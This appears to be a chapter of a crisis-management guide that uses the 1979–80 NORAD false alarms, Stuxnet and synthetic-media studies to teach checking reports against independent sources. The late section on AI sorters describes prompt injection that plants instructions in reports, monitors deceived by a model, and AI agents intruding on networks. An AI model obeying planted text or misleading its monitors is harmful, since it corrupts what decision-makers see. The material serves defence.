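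The sensors should also respond in a known order. Satellites would see a launch almost at once, coastal radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. Another radar system would see those missiles only near the end of their half-hour flight. In June 1978 that system reported an attack that no earlier sensor had seen. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the emergency call. He wrote in his *Daily Report Item* (1978) that the radar's place in the sequence made an attack very unlikely from the start. NORAD found a computer mistake within seven minutes.

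Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent the results to the other three. A duty officer at SAC could therefore see a submarine attack on two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD's computers.

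### Three levels of conference

When the data were ambiguous, the command posts held a graded conference, a warning procedure in which each level brought in more senior people and permitted stronger precautions. Hart and Goldwater give the number of conferences at each level from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who takes part | What it is for | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Deciding whether the data show a threat | 3,703 routine, and 147 about possible threats |
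| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and taking first steps to protect forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Dealing with a threat that persists | None, then or earlier |

Officers held almost seven routine conferences a day, and one about a possible threat every three or four days. Many of the conferences concerned real missiles. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that there were about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them. This practice presumably helped, because the officers knew what an ordinary launch looked like and were used to talking to one another.

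Two of the four threat assessments involved real objects. On 3 October 1979 one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The object was a spent rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom took the call at four in the morning, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar's high confidence described how well the signal fitted its software, and the other two radars were a better guide to whether there was a missile.

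During training in March 1980, the Soviet navy fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands. Computers projected a range of possible paths for one of them that covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

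False data triggered the other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, counts a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, records that staff handled the alarm without a conference at that level.

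### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing software on its own warning computers by simulating a Soviet attack, and some 1,400 simulated missiles appeared on the live displays. The system automatically sent the warning to SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the missiles were false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the warning did not look like a local glitch because several command posts were seeing it.

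According to Brown's report to Carter, enclosed in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at SAC and the Pentagon began to doubt NORAD's warning within sixty seconds because it did not match the data they received directly from the sensors. NORAD's own staff noticed the mismatch after about a minute. The satellites, their links and the radars were all working. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, though the display showed more than 200 on their way.

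The false data lasted three minutes. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which Brown wrote had judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. A National Security Archive headline has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but the word "no" was apparently left out. By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post had taken off without him. According to Brown, the nuclear forces did not move.

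Early press reports said a technician had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one until after the alarm, when it built a separate test centre for $16 million.

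Three headquarters had seen the same warning, but all three were looking at copies of one computer's output. The one set of data that had not passed through that computer exposed the warning as false.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

The next failure affected the lines between the command posts. NORAD continuously sent a filler message over these lines to check that they were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer formatted the data, and one of its chips, which cost 46 cents, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

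On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The same fault lasted much longer on the night of 3 June. The table combines the senators' report, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, and the clock times in Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Minutes from first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
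|---|---|---|
| 0 (about 2.26 a.m.) | SAC: 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | SAC rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch |
| 1 to 2 | SAC: the display soon cleared | SAC sent bomber crews to start their engines, then told them to shut down but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the northern radars | The command posts looked for the source |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, then 220 that had already landed | The Pentagon called a missile display conference |
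| About 25 | | The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off |
| 32 | | The Pentagon ended the conference, and SAC stood down a minute later |

NORAD's own screens showed no false data because they got their data by another route, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else. When SAC called, NORAD's officers truthfully replied that there was nothing, and SAC had to decide whether to trust them or its own screen.

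Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, and Hart and Goldwater list three clues. The sensors had detected no missiles. The numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. The command posts were also seeing different data, since the chip put its 2s into different messages at random. The display of 220 missiles that had already landed was an extreme case of the second clue, because anyone in Washington could have looked outside to check it.

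The third clue had been missing in November because the false data entered the system before NORAD sent out its warnings, so every headquarters received the same picture. When screens that should match differ, at least one is wrong, but matching screens may all show the same error. An intruder who alters a government's data at the source will cause the same kind of failure, and comparing the displays in two ministries will not reveal it.

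NORAD installed a program to catch the fault and then deliberately ran the system as it had been on 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June, the program failed to stop another set of false missile warnings, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD reported almost immediately that it had no confidence in the display, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. According to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

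### What NORAD changed

NORAD added software that traced each message from input to transmission, and a display that showed its own command post what it was sending to the others. It also changed the filler message used to check the lines, which had looked like an attack report with the numbers left at zero. A fault could still garble the new message but could not easily turn it into a warning.

The change most useful to other organisations was to SAC's orders. Its duty officer had been told to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare data directly from the sensors with NORAD's data before doing so. According to Budura's paper, the rule in July was that SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or direct sensor data showed an attack.

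The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open to one another, under a procedure called Voice Tell. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, a person at one centre could use it to override false computer data at another. By the mid-1980s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports, NORAD's command director was contacting the sensor sites directly whenever a launch report came in. A body that depends on a telephone or power company's status displays could do the same with one open voice line to each control room, provided the line does not run through the system it is meant to check. Every hour, the duty officer would ask the engineer to read out three or four figures from the company's own screen.

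GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony to Congress in September 1985, found that false events were still occurring after these changes, although NORAD had dealt with the known problems. Brown had warned Carter to expect more false alarms because an unrelated fault could always cause one.

The June alarm also revealed a weakness in the graded conferences. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference largely to end the incident and make clear to everybody that there was no threat. But calling one automatically triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. In the fictional country, the first stage might be a call between duty officers and the companies' control rooms, the second would add deputies and technical chiefs, and the third would be the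 seven seats. If the rules attach precautions to a stage, they also need a way to call people together without triggering those precautions.

Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the people who judge whether an attack is happening from those who decide how to respond, because the two tasks come at the same tense moment and need different kinds of thought. In the fictional country, the engineers who check whether the northern exchanges are failing should not report to the interior minister, who might want a reason to isolate those exchanges.

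### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributed the error to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive's 2012 collection dated the calls to 9 November 1979.

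That alarm apparently happened in mid-morning, Washington time, and was over within minutes. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2.26 a.m., and the number of missiles on its displays rose from 200 to 2,020, close to Gates's figures. Odom said he monitored that night's conference and found it "eerie". However, the exercise tapes were part of the November alarm, and the June alarm did not reach the level at which staff would bring in the president. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and either man could have merged two or three alarms into one. It is probably safest to treat the call as real but its date and details as uncertain.

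In November 1979 Leonid Brezhnev complained in a letter to Carter that, according to reports, neither Carter nor the US defence secretary had learned of the alarm at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as propaganda. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and was disturbed by his own side's complacency about false alerts.

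### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1% of the time. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being right, not the 99% one might assume.

In a million such moments, an attack would be under way in 100, and the sensor would detect 99 of those attacks. It would also give 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 moments. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be real. The table continues the count with further evidence.

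| Evidence | Moments with an attack | Moments without one | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One alarm, and a copy of it on a second screen | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Alarms from three independent sensors | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| One alarm, while a second independent sensor stays silent | 1 | 9,899 | 0.01% |

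The copied alarm adds no evidence because it appears whenever the first alarm does, true or false. The second, independent sensor helps because it would give a false alarm only one time in a hundred when the first one did.

Sensors that are only partly independent are much less useful than they look. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, two alarms together raise the chance of an attack to only about 8%. If the sensors were fully independent, the chance would be 50%. An official sees two warnings in either case, so she can't tell from the screens which figure applies. She has to know how the sensors work and what they share.

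In the last row, the second sensor detects nothing, which cancels the first sensor's alarm and returns the chance of an attack to its starting value. American officers reasoned roughly this way in 1979 and 1980. The reasoning depends on the second sensor working, which is why NORAD's staff confirmed that the satellites and radars were operating normally. If there is a 10% chance that the second sensor is broken or that an intruder has muted it, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 900, eleven times what it was before the alarm.

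The amount of evidence needed also depends on how likely a failure was before the alarm. Once engineers have found agents in a telephone company's routing software, the chance that some exchanges are failing might be 1 in 10. A single alarm from the same sensor then raises that chance to 92%. A body that always demands three confirmations will be slow to believe reports that were already plausible.

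The senators thought that the officers had recognised the false data well, but that "an air of confusion" followed. They asked, but did not answer, whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that came after stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one. The arithmetic supports both concerns. If stray data made a sensor give false alarms half the time, one alarm from it would only double the chance of an attack, to 1 in 5,000, and alarms from two such sensors would raise it to about 1 in 2,500. An attacker could therefore hide a real attack by first faking a few clumsy ones.

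It helps to have different people look for the fault and watch for an attack. In June 1980 the stray data affected only the feed from NORAD, so an alarm on the direct feeds would still have been as reliable as usual if somebody had been watching them.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these alarms, trusted the human safeguards less than Brown did. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for failures of organisation and design, and that the same false warnings could have ended worse during a political crisis or alongside a real Soviet test. A false alarm is more convincing in a crisis because tension raises the starting probability of an attack.

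More time would have made the officers' task easier. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged the United States to prepare to survive an attack and respond when it chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". An emergency body dealing with agents in a telephone network usually has hours, which it can use to find a second source.

### Independent sources in an AI incident

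A report is independently confirmed when a second source supports it without sharing the first source's sensors, software, network or informants. The fictional country's staff can find such sources by adding a row for each data source to the dependency map they drew for their communication channels. The displays in the secure room and at the alternate site would have identical rows, so they count as one source.

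NORAD's use of two physical effects is a good model for checking other data feeds. An intruder in a network can change what the network reports, but can't easily change the water level in a reservoir or make a dead telephone ring. The best second source is usually a person or an instrument on site.

| Source | What it can help settle | How it can lose its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer sent to an exchange | Whether telephones work there, and what the staff have seen | She reports back over the suspect network |
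| Mechanical gauge or meter | Water level, pressure, electricity used | Someone copies the figure from a screen instead of reading the dial |
| Another operator's records | Calls or power that passed between the two companies | Both companies use the same cloud host or software |
| Neighbouring country's operator | Power crossing the border, and whether calls get through | Its staff repeat figures that they received from the first country |
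| Radio receiver near a mobile mast | Whether the mast is transmitting | Nothing shared, but a working mast may still misdirect calls |

A smart meter that reports through the telephone network does not belong in the second row. Another operator's records are particularly useful because the two operators must bill each other, so each counts the same calls on its own equipment. If the northern exchanges have been down since noon, the other operator's count of calls from them should have dropped to zero at noon, whatever the status display shows.

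Informants are the easiest part of the definition to overlook. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, although officials cited several sources. In an AI incident, three ministries may receive the same security company's bulletin and each report it as its own finding. If they all use the same AI tool to summarise reports, an error in the tool will reach them all. The duty officer should therefore ask each ministry where its information came from and write the answer beside its report.

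Visiting every exchange would take too long, but the body can check a random sample. If agents have disabled a tenth of the country's exchanges and are hiding it, visits to ten randomly chosen exchanges will find at least one disabled exchange 65% of the time, and visits to 29 will do so 95% of the time. The police already have someone near most exchanges and can report by their own radio. Staff should choose the sites by throwing dice, since an intruder who could predict the choice would leave those exchanges working.

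The prime minister can use the same reasoning to weigh the driver's report. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that the northern exchanges are down, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the agents control the display. A display that shows everything working then lowers the chance of an outage only to about 3%. If a mayor would send such a report in 90% of real outages but in only 1% of cases where the telephones worked, the driver's arrival raises that chance to about 75%. These inputs are guesses, and she could reasonably dispute any of them. But on any similar figures, the driver's report should count for more than a display that intruders may control.

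### Slow tampering and an offline baseline

The Stuxnet malware, which security researchers identified in 2010, changed the speeds of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Comparing two control-room screens would not have helped the operators. International inspectors could see technicians replacing unusual numbers of centrifuges, which was evidence the malware could not alter.

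Stuxnet's recordings hid a large change. A more patient intruder can make each change too small for a comparison to catch. Suppose a monitoring program raises an alarm when a reading differs by more than 5% from its average over the previous 30 days. An intruder who shifts the reading by 0.1% of its original value each day will never set it off. The average includes the false readings and lags about 15 days behind, so the difference never exceeds about 1.6%, even though the reading is 10% wrong after a hundred days.

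A fixed baseline solves this problem. If staff had written down the normal value at the start and kept it where the intruder could not reach it, the same 5% rule would have raised the alarm after about 50 days. That is still slow, and a lower threshold would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

Averaging the differences between two independent sources over time can also reveal tampering. Say a company's meter and its neighbour's normally disagree by about 1% on any one day, in either direction, and an intruder makes the company's meter read 0.5% low. That gap is too small to notice on a single day. Over 36 days the random differences mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.17% in the average, so a steady gap of 0.5% stands out. The method fails if the two companies reset their meters to match each other every month, because each reset erases the gap.

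The offline baseline should cover software and settings as well as readings. For each exchange, staff can print a short fingerprint of the approved software, a copy of the routing tables and a list of the accounts that may change them. To check an exchange later, they should use a separate computer to calculate a new fingerprint from a copy of the exchange's storage, because an infected exchange can return the old fingerprint.

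A baseline copied after the intruder arrived will make the tampering look normal, so its age matters. OpenAI's alarm went off 68 days after its agents' first note, and Anthropic found one January intrusion only in August. Taking a baseline every month and keeping each one for at least a year would cover both cases. Comparing each baseline with the next would also help show when the changes began, and therefore which earlier information the body should doubt.

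Baselines also go out of date through routine changes. A telephone company changes its settings every week, so a three-month-old copy may differ from the live system in hundreds of places. Without a paper log of approved changes, engineers can't tell the intruder's changes from their colleagues'. Even with a good log, the comparison produces only a list of unexplained differences for people to investigate, and some of those will be clerical mistakes.

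The simplest baseline is a printed sheet showing how many calls the network normally carries at each hour of the week. In a crisis, people call their families, so the number should be well above the printed figure. If the display in the secure room shows normal call volume, someone may have replaced the live data with a recording from an ordinary day.

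## Sorting a flood of reports and synthetic media

A duty officer who has found one good source on the northern exchanges still has 6,000 unread messages about the agents, and more keep arriving. A few may contain the fact the prime minister needs, while others repeat a rumour or come from the agents themselves. Synthetic media (images, video and sound that software has generated or altered) makes sorting harder because a false report can now come with a convincing video of the event.

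### The intake desk

An intake desk is a group of staff who receive every report and decide what the ministers see. A clerk first records each report's exact words, the time and a reference number on a computer that is not connected to the suspect networks. The original stays on file under that number. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem* warns that a fabricated summary can mislead a decision-maker who never sees the source, so anyone reading a summary should be able to look up the original report.

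The clerk then tags the source and the channel separately. The source tag shows whether the sender has proved their identity and whether they saw the event or only heard about it. The channel tag shows how the message travelled, so if engineers later find an intruder in the mobile network, the desk can pull out every report that came over it.

Next, the clerk groups reports that make the same claim about the same place and time. Forty messages that pass on one video have one origin, so the desk counts them as one report. Several pictures may also have one origin. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, points out that an operator can place the same person or document in a series of invented scenes, so agreement between the pictures is weak evidence. Grouping can also merge separate events, such as outages in two neighbouring towns, so the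 clerk keeps every place name in the group.

Checking takes the most time. A checker calls the sender back, asks a police officer nearby to look, or compares the claim with a printed baseline. The desk then grades the report, often with the Admiralty system, a two-part code that many armed forces and police services use. A letter from A to F rates the source, and F means that nobody can judge its reliability. A number from 1 to 6 rates the claim, and 1 means that independent sources confirm it. The two ratings are separate because an honest person can pass on a false claim. The report from the northern mayor's driver, whom nobody at the desk knows, might start at F3, "possibly true", and move to F1 when a police officer finds the telephones dead.

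Finally, the desk passes up only the reports that bear on a pending decision. To do this, it needs a written list of those decisions from the person presiding, who updates it after each item. If the ministers are about to decide whether to isolate the northern exchanges, the desk sends up the driver's report at once, as one line with its grade, its log number and the number of separate origins. An account of what the agents did at a university stays in the log, even if it is accurate, because no pending decision depends on it.

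### What forty people can clear

If 3,000 reports arrive each hour and each takes four minutes to check, 40 checkers can clear 600 an hour. After three hours the backlog is 7,200 reports, which would take them twelve hours to clear even if no more arrived. Keeping up would take 200 checkers. A volume of 3,000 an hour is plausible. According to korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"*, Ukrainian monitors counted 2.5 million online mentions of mobilisation and related subjects between 1 February and 15 March 2026, or about 2,400 an hour, although these were not reports sent to a government desk.

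Grouping reduces the work, but not by enough. If three-quarters of the reports repeat a claim already in the log, and a clerk needs 20 seconds to sort each report, the desk needs 17 people to sort them and 50 to check the remaining 750. It has only 40 checkers, so it has to choose what to leave unchecked. The table shows one way to divide the checkers, assuming that 150 of each hour's reports come from people who can prove their identity.

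| Method | Checkers | What an hour's work gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sources first | 10 | Checks on all 150 reports | A stranger who saw something, and any mistake that officials share |
| Random sample of the rest | 20 | Checks on 300 of the other 2,850, enough to estimate the share that is true to within about six percentage points | Nine in ten of the rare reports that only one person sends |
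| Questions sent out | 10 | Answers to 150 questions | Whatever nobody thought to ask |

An adversary can double the flow of reports at almost no cost. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) observes that generating a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating one. At 6,000 reports an hour, a desk that tried to check everything would need 400 people. The ten people who send out questions would still get their 150 answers, because the desk controls how many questions it asks.

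Staff are therefore probably most useful asking questions when a decision is due within the hour. The desk could use police radio to ask 150 police stations whether their desk telephone has a dialling tone and, if not, when it stopped. Each answer comes from a known person who has just checked. But while staff ask about telephones, the agents may be moving into the water company. Some people should therefore keep sampling the unsolicited reports, which may include things that nobody at the desk has considered.

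### Synthetic media from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 a fabricated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated as breaking news, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes before the local fire department denied there had been an explosion. In 2024 synthetic scenes showed aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran's Press TV published and quickly deleted a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv, according to EDMO's *The First AI War*.

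On the social network X, volunteers attach notes to posts they think are misleading. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* found more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They made up 7 to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. A note that mentions AI doesn't prove that anyone used it, and older methods of deception remained common. In the first two weeks of the war, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) identified at least 15 videos with false captions and eight AI-generated images. A desk that looks only for AI fakes would miss genuine footage from another year or country with a false caption.

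In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels also circulated fake videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, a 2026 report on the website gen-ai.news, cites an estimate of about 130,000 views in two weeks from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. By comparison, footage of an invented Ukrainian soldier questioning his own sacrifice drew over 915,000 views in May, Euromaidan Press reported. View counts don't show whether anyone believed the clips. A desk can quickly check whether a clip of a lawmaker is real by asking the lawmaker over a channel it trusts.

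Fakes that come from a government's own ranks are more dangerous to a decision body. From June to August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, found at least 35 videos in which Russian sources appeared to have used AI to add soldiers with flags to footage of Ukrainian settlements that Russia had not taken. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) explains that the footage often shows the real settlement, so the standard check of matching landmarks to a map no longer confirms that the event happened. ISW thinks some units may have made the videos to convince their own commanders that they had met deadlines. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* quotes a pro-war Russian channel which wrote that one commander had long hidden lost ground this way, until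 he sent his superiors a video of a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground.

In October, field commanders told Vladimir Putin that they had captured the town of Dobropillya, and he announced it. Nearly three weeks later, Ukrainian forces still held lines inside the town, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The Russian defence ministry had circulated a clip of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building there. A person familiar with the Kremlin told the newspaper that staff write the next orders as if the troops held the ground they had claimed. It is unclear how far Putin was deceived, since exaggerated gains also suit his propaganda. Even after verifying a sender's identity, an intake desk should still ask what the sender would lose by reporting bad news.

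### How well people and software detect fakes

Most people do little better than chance at spotting good fakes. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people without professional experience 36 silent clips, half real and half AI-generated, and let them replay each clip as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time. They identified only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated and misjudged about half of the real clips of natural scenery, so people may also doubt genuine film of a flood or a forest fire. The study used only six clips for each method of generation, and its fakes were probably harder to spot than average because the designers had picked their best attempts.

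If half of the clips reaching a desk were fakes like those made with Veo 3, a clip that a viewer judged "AI-generated" would have a 54% chance of being fake (0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.36)), and one judged "real" would have a 53% chance of being real. The desk would therefore learn almost nothing about whether a clip was fake by having someone study it for four minutes.

Crisis footage gives similar results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 genuine clips of events such as wars and disasters. The generators produced 16,056 false continuations. Human reviewers recognised just over half of the fakes from commercial generators, and all five reviewers mistook the same 633 fakes for real footage.

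The researchers also tested seven conventional detection programs, scoring each by the chance that it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing. Programs that had scored between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests scored between 44% and 57% on this one. AI models trained specifically to detect fake video caught 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the clips on social media. Most clips that reach an intake desk would already have been shared this way.

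Still images are no easier for software. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve published detection programs on 10,000 recent images.

| Test | Judges | Fakes recognised | Real items wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips made from text | 87 untrained people | 43% | 36% |
| Liang and colleagues, commercial generators | Human reviewers | 52.9% | Not part of this figure |
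| Liang and colleagues, after simulated sharing | Specially trained AI models | 1.4% | Not part of this figure |
| LAION-Mobile, still images | Best of twelve programs | 13.5% | 5% |

In a batch of 1,000 images, half of them fake, a program matching the best result in the last row would flag 68 fakes and 25 real images. Of the 907 images it let through, 432 would be fake. A flagged image is worth a closer look, but an unflagged one is almost as likely to be fake as it was before the check.

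Commercial products may do better than these research programs, but none had reached 90% accuracy on fakes that circulated in 2024, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The commercial software that ISW used gave high-confidence results for only ten of the 35 flag videos, and it sometimes missed alterations that a trained observer could plainly see. A desk would therefore benefit from having one or two people with that training to check the few clips that a decision depends on. For other clips, its checkers should ask who filmed the event and who else was there.

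### Signed records for images

Some cameras and editing programs attach a digitally signed provenance record to a file, usually in a format called C2PA. The record states when and how somebody made or edited the image.

A valid record does not prove that the event happened, because someone can stage a scene or photograph a screen with a camera that signs its images. It also does not confirm the caption, so a genuine, properly signed picture of a fire in one town can circulate as a picture of a fire in another.

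A missing record is even weaker evidence. Most cameras in use do not make one, and Wu and colleagues note that screenshots, file conversion and processing by social media platforms can all remove it. Suppose that 5% of genuine clips and 1% of fakes reach the desk with a valid record. A missing record would then raise the chance that a clip is fake only from 50% to 51%. The Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends slower approval and separate confirmation when a record is missing, but in a flood nearly every report would trigger those steps. The rule would work better for a source that always signs its pictures. If the fictional country gave its police signing cameras, an unsigned picture from a police officer would be a reason to call her.

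A watermark is a signal that some AI generators hide in an image, and it survives some kinds of copying that remove a signed record. In March 2026 Iran's *Tehran Times* shared a satellite image that supposedly showed damage to a US radar site in Qatar. Google's detection tool found its SynthID watermark, which showed that somebody had created or altered the picture with a Google product. TechBriefly's *BBC Verify U.S. Iran conflict sees record breaking deepfake content* (2026) adds that the picture was based on a real photograph of a US base in Bahrain, taken a year earlier. A watermark is strong evidence that somebody used the tool, but a witness who brightened a real photograph with it might leave the same mark. The lack of a watermark is little evidence that an image is real, since anyone can use a generator that adds none.

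### Letting AI systems sort the intake

An AI system could read 3,000 reports in minutes, translate them and group those that describe the same event. It would replace the 17 people in the earlier example who only sort reports. A government that refused such help on principle would leave most reports unread and miss some true warnings. But it would be hard to tell whether the system had sorted the reports honestly.

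If the sorter runs on the cloud company's computers, the agents may control it. The desk would have trouble noticing, because a report at the bottom of the list looks the same whether it is unimportant or an intruder moved it there.

An adversary may be able to manipulate the sorter without having access to it. A language model receives its instructions and the reports it is sorting as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a report can act as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably, some in white text on a white page. A report to the desk could include an instruction to treat all messages from northern towns as duplicates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

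The sorter may also share the faults of the system under suspicion. If the agents run on the same model as the sorter, it may be especially likely to accept the stories they write. Monitors at Anthropic accepted a model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated. Chatbots also make mistakes about fast-moving events when nobody is attacking them. During the Iran war, Grok, the chatbot on X, told users who asked about a fabricated clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that it was real, according to UNB's *AI-generated Iran war videos*. Brookings reports that Grok also flagged videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, as deepfakes.

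The desk can reduce these risks by running a downloaded model on a computer with no network connection. Staff would need to store the model before any crisis and choose one from a developer other than the one whose systems are in doubt. The model should only attach labels from a fixed list, and it should not be able to delete a report or send one to a minister. Reports from authenticated senders should go straight to a person. With these limits, planted text could still change a label but could do nothing else.

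Clerks should also check a random 100 of the lowest-ranked reports every hour, which takes seven people. If the sorter ranks 2,900 reports an hour as unimportant, that sample has only about a 3% chance of including any particular warning, but it is much better at revealing a pattern. If planted text has made the sorter rank every report from the north low, and those reports are a tenth of the 2,900, about ten of the 100 will come from there.

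Even an honest sorter will miss some warnings. If five vital reports arrive each hour and the sorter recognises each with a probability of 90%, it has a 79% chance of missing at least one in three hours. People with urgent information therefore need a way to bypass it, such as a telephone number that a person answers, which the desk gives in advance to mayors, hospital directors and company engineers.

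### The radiation forecasts at Fukushima

People who screen reports also withhold true warnings. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's SPEEDI computer system was meant to forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material, but the power loss had cut off the data on how much each reactor was releasing. Its operators entered an assumed amount instead, so the maps showed the plume's likely direction but not the dose that people under it would receive.

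The SPEEDI operators sent new forecasts to the responsible agencies every hour. The nuclear safety agency passed a few to the prime minister's office on 12 March, but officials there treated them as background material and did not show them to Prime Minister Naoto Kan. Thousands of people from the town of Namie had moved to Tsushima, a district northwest of the plant and outside the evacuation zone. They stayed until 15 March, when wind, rain and snow deposited the heaviest contamination in that direction. The government gave the forecasts to the US military on 14 March but did not publish its first SPEEDI map until 23 March, and it published most of the others only weeks later.

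Japan's two official investigations disagreed about how useful the forecasts were. The government's investigation committee concluded that the direction alone would have helped towns choose better routes and times to leave. Parliament's commission thought the maps were too unreliable, without release data, to serve as the basis for the first evacuation orders. In 2014 the new nuclear regulator decided not to use such forecasts for evacuations. Both views can be right, since a map too rough to set an evacuation zone could still have shown Namie's mayor the danger of going northwest. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no illness among residents that it can attribute to the radiation, so the delay may have done little physical harm. Nobody knew that at the time, and the secrecy badly damaged residents' trust in the government.

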